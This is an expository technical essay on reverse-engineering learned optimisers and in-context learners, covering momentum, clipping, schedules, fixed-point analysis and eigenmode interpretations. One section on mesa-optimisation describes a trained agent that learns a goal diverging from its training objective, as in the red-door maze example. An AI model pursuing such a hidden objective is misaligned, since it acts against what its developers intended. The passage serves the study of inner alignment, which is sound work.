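# Reverse-engineering the optimisers and update rules that neural networks learn

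## What a learned optimiser is and what counts as explaining one

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its loss (a measure of its error) is low. The optimiser is the procedure that decides each adjustment. People usually write optimisers by hand, as short formulas. A learned optimiser is instead a neural network that outputs changes to another model's parameters, and it is trained to produce changes that lower that model's loss quickly. In-context learning is a related phenomenon, in which a network learns a new task from examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed. In both cases, a trained network contains a learning procedure that nobody wrote down. Reverse engineering is the attempt to recover that procedure, ideally as an algorithm short enough to write on paper.

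### The standard update rules

Explanations of learned optimisers lean heavily on the rules that people had already designed. Write $\theta_t$ for the parameters at step $t$, $f$ for the loss and $g_t = \nabla f(\theta_t)$ for the gradient, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent steps the other way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\, g_t$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The rule has no memory, so the same gradient always produces the same step.

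Momentum adds a memory, the velocity $v$:

$$v_{t+1} = \beta v_t + g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\, v_{t+1}$$

The constant $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast old gradients fade. With $\beta = 0.9$, if the gradient stays the same, the step eventually grows to ten times the length of a plain gradient descent step, while gradients that keep changing sign largely cancel.

Gradient clipping puts a ceiling $c$ on the gradient, so that one freak value cannot throw the parameters far away:

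$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\, \mathrm{clip}(g_t, -c, c)$$

Values between $-c$ and $c$ pass through unchanged, and anything beyond is cut to the threshold. (A common variant shrinks the whole gradient vector when it is too long, which preserves its direction.)

RMSProp gives each parameter its own step size:

$$s_{t+1} = \rho s_t + (1-\rho)\, g_t^2, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\, \frac{g_t}{\sqrt{s_{t+1}} + \epsilon}$$

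Here $s$ is a running average of the squared gradient, $\rho$ controls how quickly older gradients lose their influence on that average, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{s}$ shortens the steps for parameters whose gradients are consistently large and lengthens the others.

Adam combines a momentum-like average with the rescaling of RMSProp:

$$m_{t+1} = \beta_1 m_t + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = \beta_2 s_t + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

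$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{\hat s_{t+1}} + \epsilon}, \qquad \hat m_{t+1} = \frac{m_{t+1}}{1-\beta_1^{t+1}}, \quad \hat s_{t+1} = \frac{s_{t+1}}{1-\beta_2^{t+1}}$$

The average $m$ smooths the direction and $s$ sets the scale. Both are zero at $t = 0$, and the corrections marked with hats undo the bias towards zero in the early steps.

A learning-rate schedule replaces the constant $\alpha$ with a sequence $\alpha_t$ that is fixed in advance and depends only on the step number, for example a short rise followed by a long decay. The rescaling in RMSProp and Adam, by contrast, depends on the gradients.

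The quantities $v$, $s$ and $m$ make up the optimiser state, meaning whatever an optimiser remembers between steps. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, put all such rules into one form:

$$h_{t+1} = F(h_t, g_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + w^\top h_{t+1}$$

The function $F$ updates the state $h$, and the readout weights $w$ turn the state into a parameter change. For momentum, $h$ is a single number and $F$ is linear. In a learned optimiser, $h$ has many dimensions, $F$ is a neural network, and training determines both $F$ and $w$.

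### Meta-training and the two kinds of network

Work on recurrent optimisers goes back to *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, in which Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) built on fixed-weight networks that learn, which others had studied since 1990. Their case for learning the update rule was partly theoretical. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no algorithm beats random search on average over all combinatorial problems, so an algorithm can only do better by specialising in some class of them. A learned optimiser specialises in its task family, the set of related problems on which it trains.

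Their optimiser was a two-layer LSTM (a recurrent network with a gated memory) with 20 hidden units per layer. It updated each parameter of the target model separately, using the same LSTM weights for every parameter but a separate hidden state for each. This kept the optimiser tiny even when it trained models with tens of thousands of parameters. It also made later analysis much easier, because at each step the optimiser takes in one number and outputs one number for each parameter.

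Meta-training, the process that sets the LSTM's weights $\phi$, has two loops. In the inner loop the LSTM trains a model on one task drawn from the family, producing parameters $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots, \theta_T$. The outer loop then adjusts $\phi$ to lower

$$J(\phi) = \operatorname{average\ over\ tasks\ } f \text{ of } \big( f(\theta_1) + f(\theta_2) + \dots + f(\theta_T) \big)$$

which is the loss summed over the whole inner run. Andrychowicz and colleagues gave every step the same weight in this sum. Counting only the final loss would match the real aim more closely, but then only the last step supplies a training signal. They computed the gradient with respect to $\phi$ by backpropagating through 20 inner steps at a time, and they ignored the fact that $\phi$ also influences which gradients the LSTM will meet, which spared them second derivatives. The outer optimiser was Adam, so a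 hand-written rule trained the learned one.

On new random quadratic functions in ten dimensions, the LSTM reduced the loss substantially faster over 100 steps than gradient descent, RMSProp, Adam and Nesterov momentum. The comparison was reasonable but not exhaustive, because the team tuned only the learning rate of each competing optimiser and left its other settings at their defaults.

The inner loop can be only partly learned. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, describes models that keep the ordinary gradient step and learn only the starting point, and models that replace the step with a recurrent network, as the LSTM optimiser does.

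In-context learning moves the inner loop inside a single network. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to predict $f(x_n)$ from sequences of the form $x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \dots, x_n$. Each sequence used a newly drawn function $f$, so memorising one function would not help. The outer loop is ordinary training over many such sequences. The inner loop, if there is one, runs while the trained network processes a single sequence, with its weights fixed. Judged only by its inputs and outputs, such a network is a learning algorithm like any other. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that least squares, the estimator that minimises the summed squared error on the given examples, is also an in-context learner for linear models.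 The network differs from least squares in that optimisation over many prompts produced its procedure.

One formula covers both kinds of network. Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, write a prediction for a new input $x$, given a task's data $D$, as

$$\hat y = f_\gamma\big(x,\; g_\varphi(D)\big)$$

In a learned optimiser, the trained part is $g_\varphi$, which turns data into weights for a model $f$ of fixed design. In an in-context learner, $g$ passes the examples along unchanged, and the trained part is $f_\gamma$. The split is partly a convention, since $f$ can absorb any computation that $g$ performs, but it matters for reverse engineering. A learned optimiser's updates can be observed directly as changes to another model's parameters. Inside a transformer, as Mittal and colleagues note, it is hard to tell which activations hold what the network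 has learned about the task and which are part of computing the prediction. An investigator therefore has to find the inner model, if there is one, before asking how it is updated.

### Two uses of "mesa-optimisation"

Mesa-optimisation is optimisation that a trained network itself carries out, as opposed to optimisation by the training process that produced it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues coined the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) as a counterpart to "meta-optimisation". Under their definition, a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Behaviour alone does not qualify. A bottle cap, for example, was designed by someone who searched for a way to keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself runs no search.

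Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimiser and its loss the base objective. If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, the criterion that network actually uses is its mesa-objective, which no programmer specified. They imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and both goals would lead to the same behaviour in the training mazes. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent that seeks red things would navigate skilfully to the wrong place. They call the task of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective the inner alignment problem.

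"Risks from Learned Optimization" explicitly excludes the kind of learned optimiser that Andrychowicz and colleagues built, because that network was trained to optimise. Mesa-optimisation is supposed to arise when a network is trained on some other task and searching happens to help.

A weaker use came later. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, studied transformers trained to predict the next element $s_{t+1}$ of a sequence. They proposed that the network, as it reads, fits a temporary linear model $\Phi$ to the sequence so far by gradient steps on

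$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\| s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \big\|^2$$

and then predicts with that model. They call this loss the mesa-objective. In this sense any internal descent on a loss built from the context is mesa-optimisation. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) adopts the same sense and proves, for a one-layer linear transformer, that training converges to one gradient step on a least-squares problem if the first element of the sequences satisfies a certain condition.

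Von Oswald and colleagues offer their result as a concrete toy model for the 2019 theory. It is one in a limited respect, because training for one thing produced an optimisation procedure that nobody built in. But the mesa-objective is squared prediction error on the recent past, which is very nearly the base objective restricted to data already seen. It ranks temporary models by how well they fit, rather than ranking outcomes in the world. Whether it meets the 2019 definition at all is debatable, since one gradient step is a minimal form of search and a layer can compute the gradient of a loss without representing the loss.

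The literature often conflates the two uses. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes in-context learning as a form of mesa-optimisation and credits both papers, but it also calls for more rigorous ways to distinguish mesa-optimisation from other kinds of in-context learning. *Institutional AI* (2026) defines the term by objectives that diverge from the training goal, then lists the in-context results as further development of the same hypothesis. This is premature, because a transformer that fits a regression in its activations is evidence that networks can acquire optimisation procedures but does not show whether they acquire goals of their own.

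### Four grades of evidence

The weakest evidence that a network runs algorithm A is that the network's outputs match A's. Reading A's intermediate quantities out of the activations with a probe is better evidence, and changing those quantities and seeing the behaviour change as it would under A is better still. The strongest evidence is finding that the weights equal a known construction of A.

A small example shows why matching outputs cannot settle the matter. Take two data points, $(x, y) = (1, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$, and fit $y = wx$ by least squares. The closed-form solution divides $\sum xy = 8$ by $\sum x^2 = 5$ and gives $w = 1.6$. Gradient descent from $w = 0$ with learning rate 0.1 follows the rule

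$$w \leftarrow w - 0.1\,(5w - 8)$$

and passes through 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5 on its way to 1.6. Asked about $x = 3$, both methods answer 4.8. No set of predictions on this data will separate a network that divides from a network that descends for long enough. Now double the inputs to 2 and 4 and leave everything else alone. The closed form gives $w = 0.8$. Gradient descent with the same learning rate jumps between 0 and 1.6 for ever. So behaviour can sometimes tell two algorithms apart, but only on inputs where they disagree, and these may lie well outside the data on which the network trained.

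Akyürek and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. Their main measure was the average squared difference between two learners' predictions, which by design ignores how each learner arrived at them. On noiseless regression in eight dimensions, a 16-layer transformer stayed within 0.01 of least squares for almost any number of examples. This rules out nearest-neighbour lookup and a single gradient step, both of which matched its predictions clearly less well. With fewer than eight examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the transformer agreed with the smallest of them. Gradient descent started from zero and run to convergence also ends at the smallest, so even this finer match does not distinguish gradient descent from the closed-form solution.

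A network can produce good answers without running an optimisation procedure. Amos describes "fully amortised" models, which map a problem's description directly to an approximate solution and do not evaluate the objective after training. In one of his examples, such a model takes 0.4 milliseconds to process a batch of 1,024 problems, while solving them from scratch to the same quality would take 8 seconds.

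A probe is a small model trained to read some quantity from a network's activations. Akyürek and colleagues probed for two quantities: the vector $X^\top y$, which sums each input multiplied by its label, and the least-squares weight vector. On a four-dimensional problem, the first became readable around layer 7 and the second around layer 12, which is the order in which a regression algorithm would need them. A flexible probe can do some of the computing itself, so they also probed a control transformer. It was trained on a task with one fixed weight vector, so it had nothing to learn from the examples. Probes on the control were significantly worse at recovering $X^\top y$. The result still does not single out an algorithm, because the team chose quantities that they expected both gradient descent and ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) to compute. A successful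 probe also shows only that a quantity is present, and the network may not use it.

Causal interventions can test whether a network uses the information that a probe finds in its hidden state. Maheswaranathan and colleagues took a recurrent optimiser trained on the Rosenbrock function, a two-parameter test problem with a curved valley, and shifted its hidden state along one direction. This added a positive or negative offset to the parameter change that the optimiser produced for each gradient, just as changing the velocity does in momentum. The result shows that the optimiser uses this part of its state as a velocity, which a probe alone could not show. However, the experiment tests only one mechanism in one step, and a network may use others alongside momentum.

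Comparing a trained network's weights with an algorithm requires a construction, which is a set of weights chosen to run that algorithm. A construction alone proves only that the architecture could run the algorithm. Akyürek and colleagues gave constructions for both algorithms in the example above. With a constant number of layers, a transformer can take one gradient step using a hidden size proportional to the dimension $d$ of the problem, or add one example to a closed-form ridge solution using a hidden size proportional to $d^2$. These constructions don't show which of the two algorithms training finds, if either.

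Von Oswald and colleagues could identify the algorithm that a very small network had learned from its weights. They trained a single layer of linear self-attention, which combines its inputs by plain dot products, on inputs in which each element was already paired with its predecessor. The trained weight matrices nearly exactly matched the pattern that they had derived for one step of gradient descent. The layer's loss matched that of the derived step, and averaging the trained weights with the derived ones barely reduced performance. The comparison has to use products of the weight matrices, since many different pairs of matrices multiply out to the same computation. The results were less conclusive for deeper linear networks. The trained weights were again highly regular, and 16 numbers per attention head could replace 3,200, but von Oswald and colleagues could not map the resulting formula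 exactly onto the multi-step algorithm that they had derived. They returned to probes to argue that the network was running something like it.

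## Momentum in recurrent optimisers, read from their internal dynamics

Maheswaranathan and colleagues asked how a trained optimiser can beat well-tuned hand-written ones, and whether it does so by combining known techniques or by something new. They found, in part, that near certain hidden states a recurrent optimiser behaves almost exactly like a sum of momentum terms, each with its own memory length and learning rate. How much this explains depends on how much of the optimisation happens near those states.

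Like Andrychowicz and colleagues, they applied one small recurrent network to each parameter separately. They used a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. Its only input was that parameter's gradient, so it had no access to the loss, the step number or anything about the other parameters. In the general form $h_{t+1} = F(h_t, g_t)$, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + w^\top h_{t+1}$, $F$ is the GRU's state update and $h$ is its vector of hidden units. Any information about past gradients must therefore be stored in $h$.

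The team trained a separate optimiser for each of four task families:

- Linear regression: random problems $f(\theta) = \tfrac12\|A\theta - b\|^2$ with five parameters.
- Rosenbrock: the function $(1-x)^2 + 100(y-x^2)^2$, from many different starting points.
- Two moons: a network with three hidden layers and 8,577 parameters, which has to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points.
- MNIST: a convolutional network with 82,250 parameters, which classifies handwritten digits. Each gradient came from a batch of 100 images, so only this task had noisy gradients.

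The outer loop minimised the average loss over an inner run. According to the *Appendix for Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, the team backpropagated through all 200 steps of each run because cutting a run into shorter pieces, as Andrychowicz and colleagues had done, biases the outer gradient. Meta-training took 5,000 outer steps, each averaged over 32 runs, and finished in a few hours on one TPU core.

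For every task they also tuned momentum, RMSProp and Adam. For each optimiser, they drew 2,500 random settings from a grid, kept the one with the best average loss, and checked that it did not lie on the edge of the grid. This comparison was much stricter than the one the earlier LSTM had faced. On 64 random test problems per task, the learned optimiser still had the lowest average loss in all four families. Averaging over the run rewards early progress, because the loss is largest at the start. On linear regression, momentum kept reducing the loss late in the run, and the learned optimiser had the lower average because of its early steps.

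### Update functions

At any given hidden state, the optimiser turns one number, the gradient, into another, the parameter change. Maheswaranathan and colleagues plot this relation and call it the update function:

$$\Delta\theta(g) = w^\top F(h, g)$$

The size of the curve's slope at $g = 0$ is the effective learning rate at that state. The plot is a single curve however many hidden units the network has, so one can compare it directly with the curves of hand-written rules.

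For gradient descent the curve is a straight line through the origin with slope $-\alpha$, and it never changes. Clipping flattens both ends of the line. For momentum, substituting the velocity update into the parameter update gives

$$\Delta\theta = -\alpha\beta v - \alpha g$$

where $v$ is the velocity before the step. The velocity shifts the whole line up or down and leaves the slope alone. Take $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.9$. With zero velocity, gradients of 0 and 1 produce changes of 0 and $-0.1$. With a velocity of 2 they produce $-0.18$ and $-0.28$, so the same offset of $-0.18$ applies at both gradients. In RMSProp the state tilts the line instead: a larger average squared gradient makes it shallower.

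Curves from several hidden states of a learned optimiser can therefore suggest which mechanism it uses. But each curve describes only one state, and momentum also requires the offset to build up while gradients agree and to shrink by the same factor $\beta$ at every step once the gradients stop. Checking this requires a description of how $h$ changes from step to step.

### Finding the fixed points

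A GRU's hidden state has one dimension per unit, and a nonlinear rule $F$ updates it at each step, so there is no general way to summarise its motion in a short formula. The motion becomes simple near a fixed point, a state $h^*$ that satisfies $h^* = F(h^*, g^*)$ while the gradient stays at a constant value $g^*$.

The technique for finding these points comes from neuroscience-inspired work on recurrent networks by Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*. (Sussillo is also an author of the optimiser study.) They described a network by the speed and direction in which its state moves, $\dot x = F(x)$, and then minimised

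$$q(x) = \tfrac12\,|F(x)|^2$$

which is zero exactly where the state stands still. They ran the minimisation many times, starting from states that the network visits in normal use. Simply running the network until it settles would find only the stable points. Minimising $q$ also finds saddles, which attract the state from most directions and repel it along a few, as well as "slow points", where the state barely moves.

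Sussillo and Barak studied a network of 1,000 units that had to remember three bits and flip them on command. Searching from 600 starting states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits, and saddles lay between them. When Sussillo and Barak gradually strengthened the input pulse that flips a bit, the network's path passed closer and closer to a saddle before it switched to the other memory, so the saddle was part of the switching mechanism.

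Sussillo and Barak also tested whether linear approximations could replace a whole network. They took a 100-unit network that averaged its last two inputs and replaced it with a set of linear systems, one for each slow point, using the one whose slow point was nearest at each moment. When a new input arrives, the network has to store it and move the previous input into a second memory slot. The linear systems differed from the original network by a mean squared error of 0.0067 when storing the new input and 0.074 when moving the previous one. They chose simple tasks on purpose and left open whether the method would help with harder ones.

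An optimiser moves in discrete steps, so the quantity to minimise becomes $\tfrac12\|F(h, g^*) - h\|^2$. Maheswaranathan and colleagues began with $g^* = 0$. This is the natural choice for momentum, because the gradient approaches zero as an inner run converges, and the hidden state should then settle at a fixed point for zero gradient.

### How an eigenvalue becomes a momentum constant

Let $h^*$ be a fixed point for zero gradient and let $\delta_t = h_t - h^*$ be the displacement from it. If the displacement and the gradient are both small, a first-order expansion of $F$ gives

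$$\delta_{t+1} \approx J\,\delta_t + b\,g_t, \qquad J = \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}, \quad b = \frac{\partial F}{\partial g}$$

with both derivatives taken at $h^*$ and $g = 0$. The matrix $J$, the Jacobian, records how the next value of each hidden unit responds to the current value of every other. The vector $b$ records how the gradient enters.

The Jacobian mixes the units together, but a change of coordinates separates them. A left eigenvector $u_j$ of $J$ satisfies $u_j^\top J = \beta_j u_j^\top$ for some number $\beta_j$, its eigenvalue. Define a new coordinate $v_{j,t} = u_j^\top \delta_t$, and multiply the equation for $\delta_{t+1}$ by $u_j^\top$:

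$$v_{j,t+1} = \beta_j\, v_{j,t} + a_j\, g_t, \qquad a_j = u_j^\top b$$

Apart from the factor $a_j$, this is the velocity update of classical momentum, with the eigenvalue $\beta_j$ acting as the momentum constant. A network with $N$ hidden units has $N$ such coordinates, called modes, which evolve independently.

If $J$ has a full set of eigenvectors, the displacement is a sum of modes, and the parameter change becomes

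$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = w^\top h^* + \sum_j c_j\, v_{j,t+1}$$

where $c_j$ measures how strongly mode $j$ reaches the readout. The term $w^\top h^*$ has to be close to zero in a working optimiser, since otherwise the parameter would keep drifting after the gradient had vanished. Each mode then behaves like momentum with constant $\beta_j$ and learning rate $\alpha_j = -a_j c_j$. The learning rates of all the modes add up to minus the slope of the update function at the fixed point, which ties this description back to the curves.

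The appendix measures the coordinates from the origin instead of from the fixed point, so each of its equations includes a constant. One intermediate step contains $v_t + v^*$ where the algebra requires $v_t - v^*$. With the plus sign, $h^*$ would not be a fixed point when the gradient is zero. The error affects only the constant, so the momentum result still holds.

Eigenvalues can also be complex, in which case the corresponding mode oscillates as it fades. The magnitude $|\beta_j|$ sets how quickly it fades. The velocity in classical momentum does not oscillate by itself.

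Two modes are enough to show what the eigenvalues mean. Suppose that one has $\beta = 0.9$ and the other $\beta = 0.2$, that both have the same learning rate, and that the gradient stays constant. After $t$ steps, a mode has grown to $(1-\beta^t)/(1-\beta)$ times its first step:

| Steps of constant gradient | Mode with β = 0.9 | Mode with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.20 |
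| 5 | 4.10 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 8.78 | 1.25 |
| Limit | 10.00 | 1.25 |

If the gradient then changes sign, as it does when the parameter overshoots a minimum, the fast mode reverses at once, going from 1.25 to $0.2 \times 1.25 - 1 = -0.75$. The slow mode falls from 10 to 8, then to 6.2, and takes seven steps to change sign. Until then, it moves the parameter further in the wrong direction, while the fast mode pulls weakly the other way.

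Lucas, Sun and colleagues (2018) had already proposed an optimiser that exploits this combination, in *Aggregated Momentum*. It keeps several velocities with different constants and averages them at each step. A large $\beta$ gives high speed along directions where the gradient is small but steady, because the velocity grows in proportion to $1/(1-\beta)$, but it also causes oscillation. The velocities with smaller constants damp the oscillation. The default constants are 0, 0.9 and 0.99, which let the velocities build up to 1, 10 and 100 times a single step. Lucas and colleagues tuned each optimiser's settings and trained a network to compress and reconstruct MNIST digits. The average test error over 15 runs was 2.96 for aggregated momentum, 3.13 for Nesterov momentum, 3.45 for classical momentum and 3.72 for Adam.

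A linearised learned optimiser generalises this rule, because each of its modes has its own learning rate. Lucas and colleagues show that Nesterov momentum is a special case with two velocities, one with constant $\beta$ and one with constant 0, whose learning rates are in the ratio $\beta : 1$. A single slow eigenvalue therefore does not distinguish classical momentum from Nesterov momentum, and one also has to check whether the fast modes have learning rates large enough to matter.

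### What the trained optimisers do

Any smooth recurrent network with a stable fixed point, even one with random weights, takes the form of aggregated momentum near that point. The claim that an optimiser has learned momentum therefore needs evidence of properties that training might not have produced. The hidden state must spend time near a fixed point, and at least one mode must both have a long memory and substantially affect the parameters.

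The trained optimisers met both conditions on linear regression, Rosenbrock and two moons. The hidden states for all test problems converged to the same fixed point, and the variance between them fell to zero. Around this point, the states where $h$ barely moves lay roughly along a line. Moving along the line shifted the update function up or down, as a change of velocity does in classical momentum. The earlier intervention on the Rosenbrock optimiser moved the state along this line. A single mode dominated the Jacobian on Rosenbrock, and one or two modes seemed to account for the dynamics across the three tasks.

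The clearest case was an optimiser that learned only momentum. Maheswaranathan and colleagues noticed that one of the networks they were training on linear regression matched the performance of tuned momentum. In the appendix, they show that nearly all the variation in its hidden state lay along one direction, and that one eigenvalue was clearly separated from the rest. The momentum constant and learning rate of that eigenvalue's mode matched the best settings they had found by tuning momentum directly, which they could also derive analytically.

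A task family can have a best momentum constant because of its curvature. For a single quadratic whose steepest direction is $\kappa$ times as curved as its flattest, the classical theory of momentum gives

$$\beta = \left(\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}-1}{\sqrt{\kappa}+1}\right)^2$$

or about 0.67 for $\kappa = 100$ and 0.88 for $\kappa = 1000$. A network that arrives at the right constant has in effect absorbed a fact about the curvature of its training problems. The match did not exist at the outset, either. When the team repeated the calculation at successive stages of meta-training, the two values of the leading mode moved towards the optimum.

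They then kept only the leading mode and ran it by itself as an optimiser. It behaved almost exactly like the full nonlinear network. This is stronger evidence than the eigenvalues alone, because it shows that the mode is sufficient and the rest of the network contributes almost nothing on these problems, so the GRU reduces to two numbers and a one-line formula.

The reduction held only at that stage. With more meta-training, the optimiser began to outperform momentum. Since one mode with the best possible constants is by definition tuned momentum, the extra performance must have come from additional modes, as in aggregated momentum, or from nonlinear behaviour that the Jacobian leaves out. The method therefore explains the learned optimiser most completely at the stage when it had no advantage over momentum.

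The MNIST optimiser's hidden states came to rest at different places along a curve of approximate fixed points rather than all converging to the same point, so the variance between parameters stayed high. At one of these points, several modes had large learning rates. Displacing the state along the second, third or fourth of them shifted the update function vertically, an effect interpreted in the appendix as momentum with several timescales. Displacing it along the first, which runs along the curve of fixed points, mainly changed the slope. "Momentum" still fairly describes the modes that produce shifts, but it no longer refers to one compact mechanism, and the appendix reports no MNIST experiment in which a few isolated modes reproduce the full optimiser. That matters because MNIST is the largest of the four tasks and the only one with noisy gradients, and in both respects it is the closest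 to ordinary network training.

A limited search found no repeat of this fixed-point analysis on an optimiser from 2025 or 2026. In the closest recent work, *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) describes an optimiser whose memory is easy to inspect by design. It stores averages of past gradients in slots, each covering a separate stretch of time. In the basic version, the newest slot holds one gradient, and the older slots average up to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 gradients. At each step, a network with 37,389 parameters assigns a weight to every slot, and the update is the negative of the weighted sum.

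Such a design allows a direct comparison between its weights and those of a known rule. Momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ would spread its weight over six full slots as roughly 10, 17, 25, 27, 17 and 4 per cent, newest first, at every step. The weights that Choi and colleagues plotted, for one group of parameters in a graph network, changed from step to step, so no single momentum constant describes them. They also differed from the weights that best reproduced Adam's step at the same point in training. Switching to Adam at that point led to a final training loss of 0.30, compared with 0.25 for the learned optimiser, though Adam ran with default settings. The plots show which gradients the optimiser uses but not how the network computes the weights, which is harder to reverse-engineer.

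### Far from a fixed point

A linear approximation holds only where the terms it drops are small. Sussillo and Barak require the linear term of the expansion to be larger than the quadratic one. This condition has to be checked case by case, because distance from a fixed point alone does not determine whether it holds. The state of one network they trained to produce sine waves circled far from any fixed point, but the linear approximation still predicted the frequencies well, because the linear term was at least twice the size of the quadratic term on every path.

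An optimiser with a single hidden unit shows how linearisation can fail. Let the state follow $h_{t+1} = \tanh(0.9\,h_t + g_t)$, and let the parameter change be proportional to $-h_{t+1}$. The fixed point for zero gradient is $h^* = 0$, where the eigenvalue is 0.9. Linearisation therefore predicts that a constant gradient of any size will accumulate to ten times its value. The state settles at 9.7 times a gradient of 0.01, close to the prediction, but at only 5.0 times a gradient of 0.1 and 0.95 times a gradient of 1. The network therefore acts as momentum for small gradients but accumulates large ones very little, and the eigenvalue at the fixed point does not capture this change.

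A GRU contains saturating functions of the same kind, and some gradients on the Rosenbrock task are in the hundreds. Large gradients tend to come early in a run, before the hidden state has converged, and the meta-training objective gives the most weight to those early steps. The momentum description is therefore most accurate late in the run, after most of the reduction in loss has happened.

The linear form $J\delta + bg$ also cannot represent gradient clipping, learning-rate schedules or step-size adaptation, all of which these optimisers use. Each requires an update function that bends or changes slope. In the linear form, the state and the gradient contribute separate terms that add, so a change of state can shift the update function but cannot change its slope or make it bend. Finding these mechanisms requires examining the full nonlinear network or comparing its behaviour at different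 points in the state space.

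## Clipping, schedules and step-size adaptation in the same optimisers

Unlike its linear approximation, the full network has an effective learning rate that depends on the hidden state:

$$\alpha(h) = \left|\, w^\top \frac{\partial F}{\partial g}(h, 0)\, \right|$$

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found signs of clipping, schedules and adaptation to earlier gradients in their optimisers, and on MNIST the learning rate also differed between layers. The evidence for all of these is mainly plots of update functions at chosen states, which show how an optimiser would respond in one step but not how much that response contributes to a whole run.

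### Clipping

The team plotted each optimiser's update function at its initial state. The curves flatten at large gradients, so that beyond some point a larger gradient hardly increases the parameter change. A GRU with a linear readout cannot avoid this. At each step, every hidden unit moves to a weighted average of its old value and a candidate value between −1 and 1. Units that start within that range stay there, which puts a ceiling on the update:

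$$|\Delta\theta| = |w^\top h_{t+1}| \le \sum_i |w_i|$$

An untrained GRU has such a ceiling too, so saturation alone is not evidence of learned clipping. But meta-training can determine where the curve flattens relative to the gradients that actually occur. The distribution of gradients, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues plot below each curve, therefore matters as much as the curve.

On linear regression the update function was close to a straight line over the gradients that occurred, so the optimiser hardly clipped. On Rosenbrock it used much more of the function's saturating part. The team tentatively attributes this to the sharp change in curvature around the valley. On the valley floor at $(0.5, 0.25)$, the gradient of the Rosenbrock function is $(-1, 0)$. At $(2, 0)$, well outside the valley, it is $(3202, -800)$. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 would change $x$ by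 0.001 at the first point and by 3.2 at the second, enough to land on the other side of the valley. Lowering the rate would prevent the jump but make the already slow progress along the floor even slower. With a ceiling on the update, the optimiser can keep a high rate in the valley and still avoid such a jump if it lands outside.

On MNIST the curve turns down past a certain gradient size, so larger gradients produce smaller updates. The hand-written clipping rule never does this. The team found the same shape with several random seeds, so it is not an accident of one training run, but they could not say what purpose it serves, if any. A network could produce this shape by subtracting one saturating unit from another. For example, $2\tanh(g) - \tanh(g/3)$ rises to about 1.36 near $g = 1.75$ and then falls towards 1.

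The bend may serve to limit the effect of noise. MNIST was the only task with noisy gradients, and an unusually large gradient there may reflect an odd batch of images more than the slope of the average loss, in which case a weaker response would be sensible. If noise is the cause, training the same optimiser on gradients from the full dataset should make the bend disappear.

To test whether clipping matters on Rosenbrock, one could remove it by extending the straight middle part of the update function to all gradients. Runs on Rosenbrock should then diverge or slow down, while runs on linear regression should barely change. The hidden state would need the same extension as the output, because a saturated state also limits how much of a large gradient the optimiser carries into later steps.

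In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) ran the opposite experiment, adding an external clip to a much larger optimiser. They had meta-trained it on a wide range of tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months of computing. When VeLO trained graph neural networks to predict properties of materials, it reduced the training loss about as well as Adam, but the resulting models did worse on test data. Limiting the gradient norm to 0.01 before the gradients reached VeLO fixed the problem. Any saturation VeLO had learned therefore did not have the same effect as clipping at that threshold.

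### Schedules from drift at zero gradient

The GRU optimisers have no input for the step number, so a schedule requires some internal record of elapsed time. To look for one, Maheswaranathan and colleagues fed the optimisers a gradient of zero at every step and followed the state as it evolved by itself:

$$h_{t+1} = F(h_t, 0)$$

The state drifted from its starting position towards a fixed point. A parameter with zero gradient should not move during this drift, so $w^\top h$ has to stay close to zero along the whole path. The state can still move in directions orthogonal to $w$, which don't affect the readout. This movement has no immediate effect on the parameter, but it can change how strongly the network responds to the next gradient, because $F$ is nonlinear.

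A small example shows how this can produce warm-up and decay without a step counter. Let an optimiser hold two quantities, $p$ and $q$, that both start at 1. At each step $p$ shrinks to 0.95 of its value and $q$ to 0.7 of its value, and the parameter change is $-(p-q)\,g$. If the gradient is zero, the parameter stays put. The effective learning rate after $t$ steps is

$$\alpha_t = 0.95^t - 0.7^t$$

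It starts at zero, peaks at 0.62 after six steps, and falls to 0.36 after 20 steps and 0.08 after 50. The distance the state has travelled serves as the measure of elapsed time.

All four optimisers drifted in this way, but only those trained on linear regression and MNIST showed a clear schedule, in which the effective learning rate rose and then fell. These plots leave out the effect of gradients on the optimiser's state. In a real run, gradients also change the state, so the rate at a given step may differ from the plotted one.

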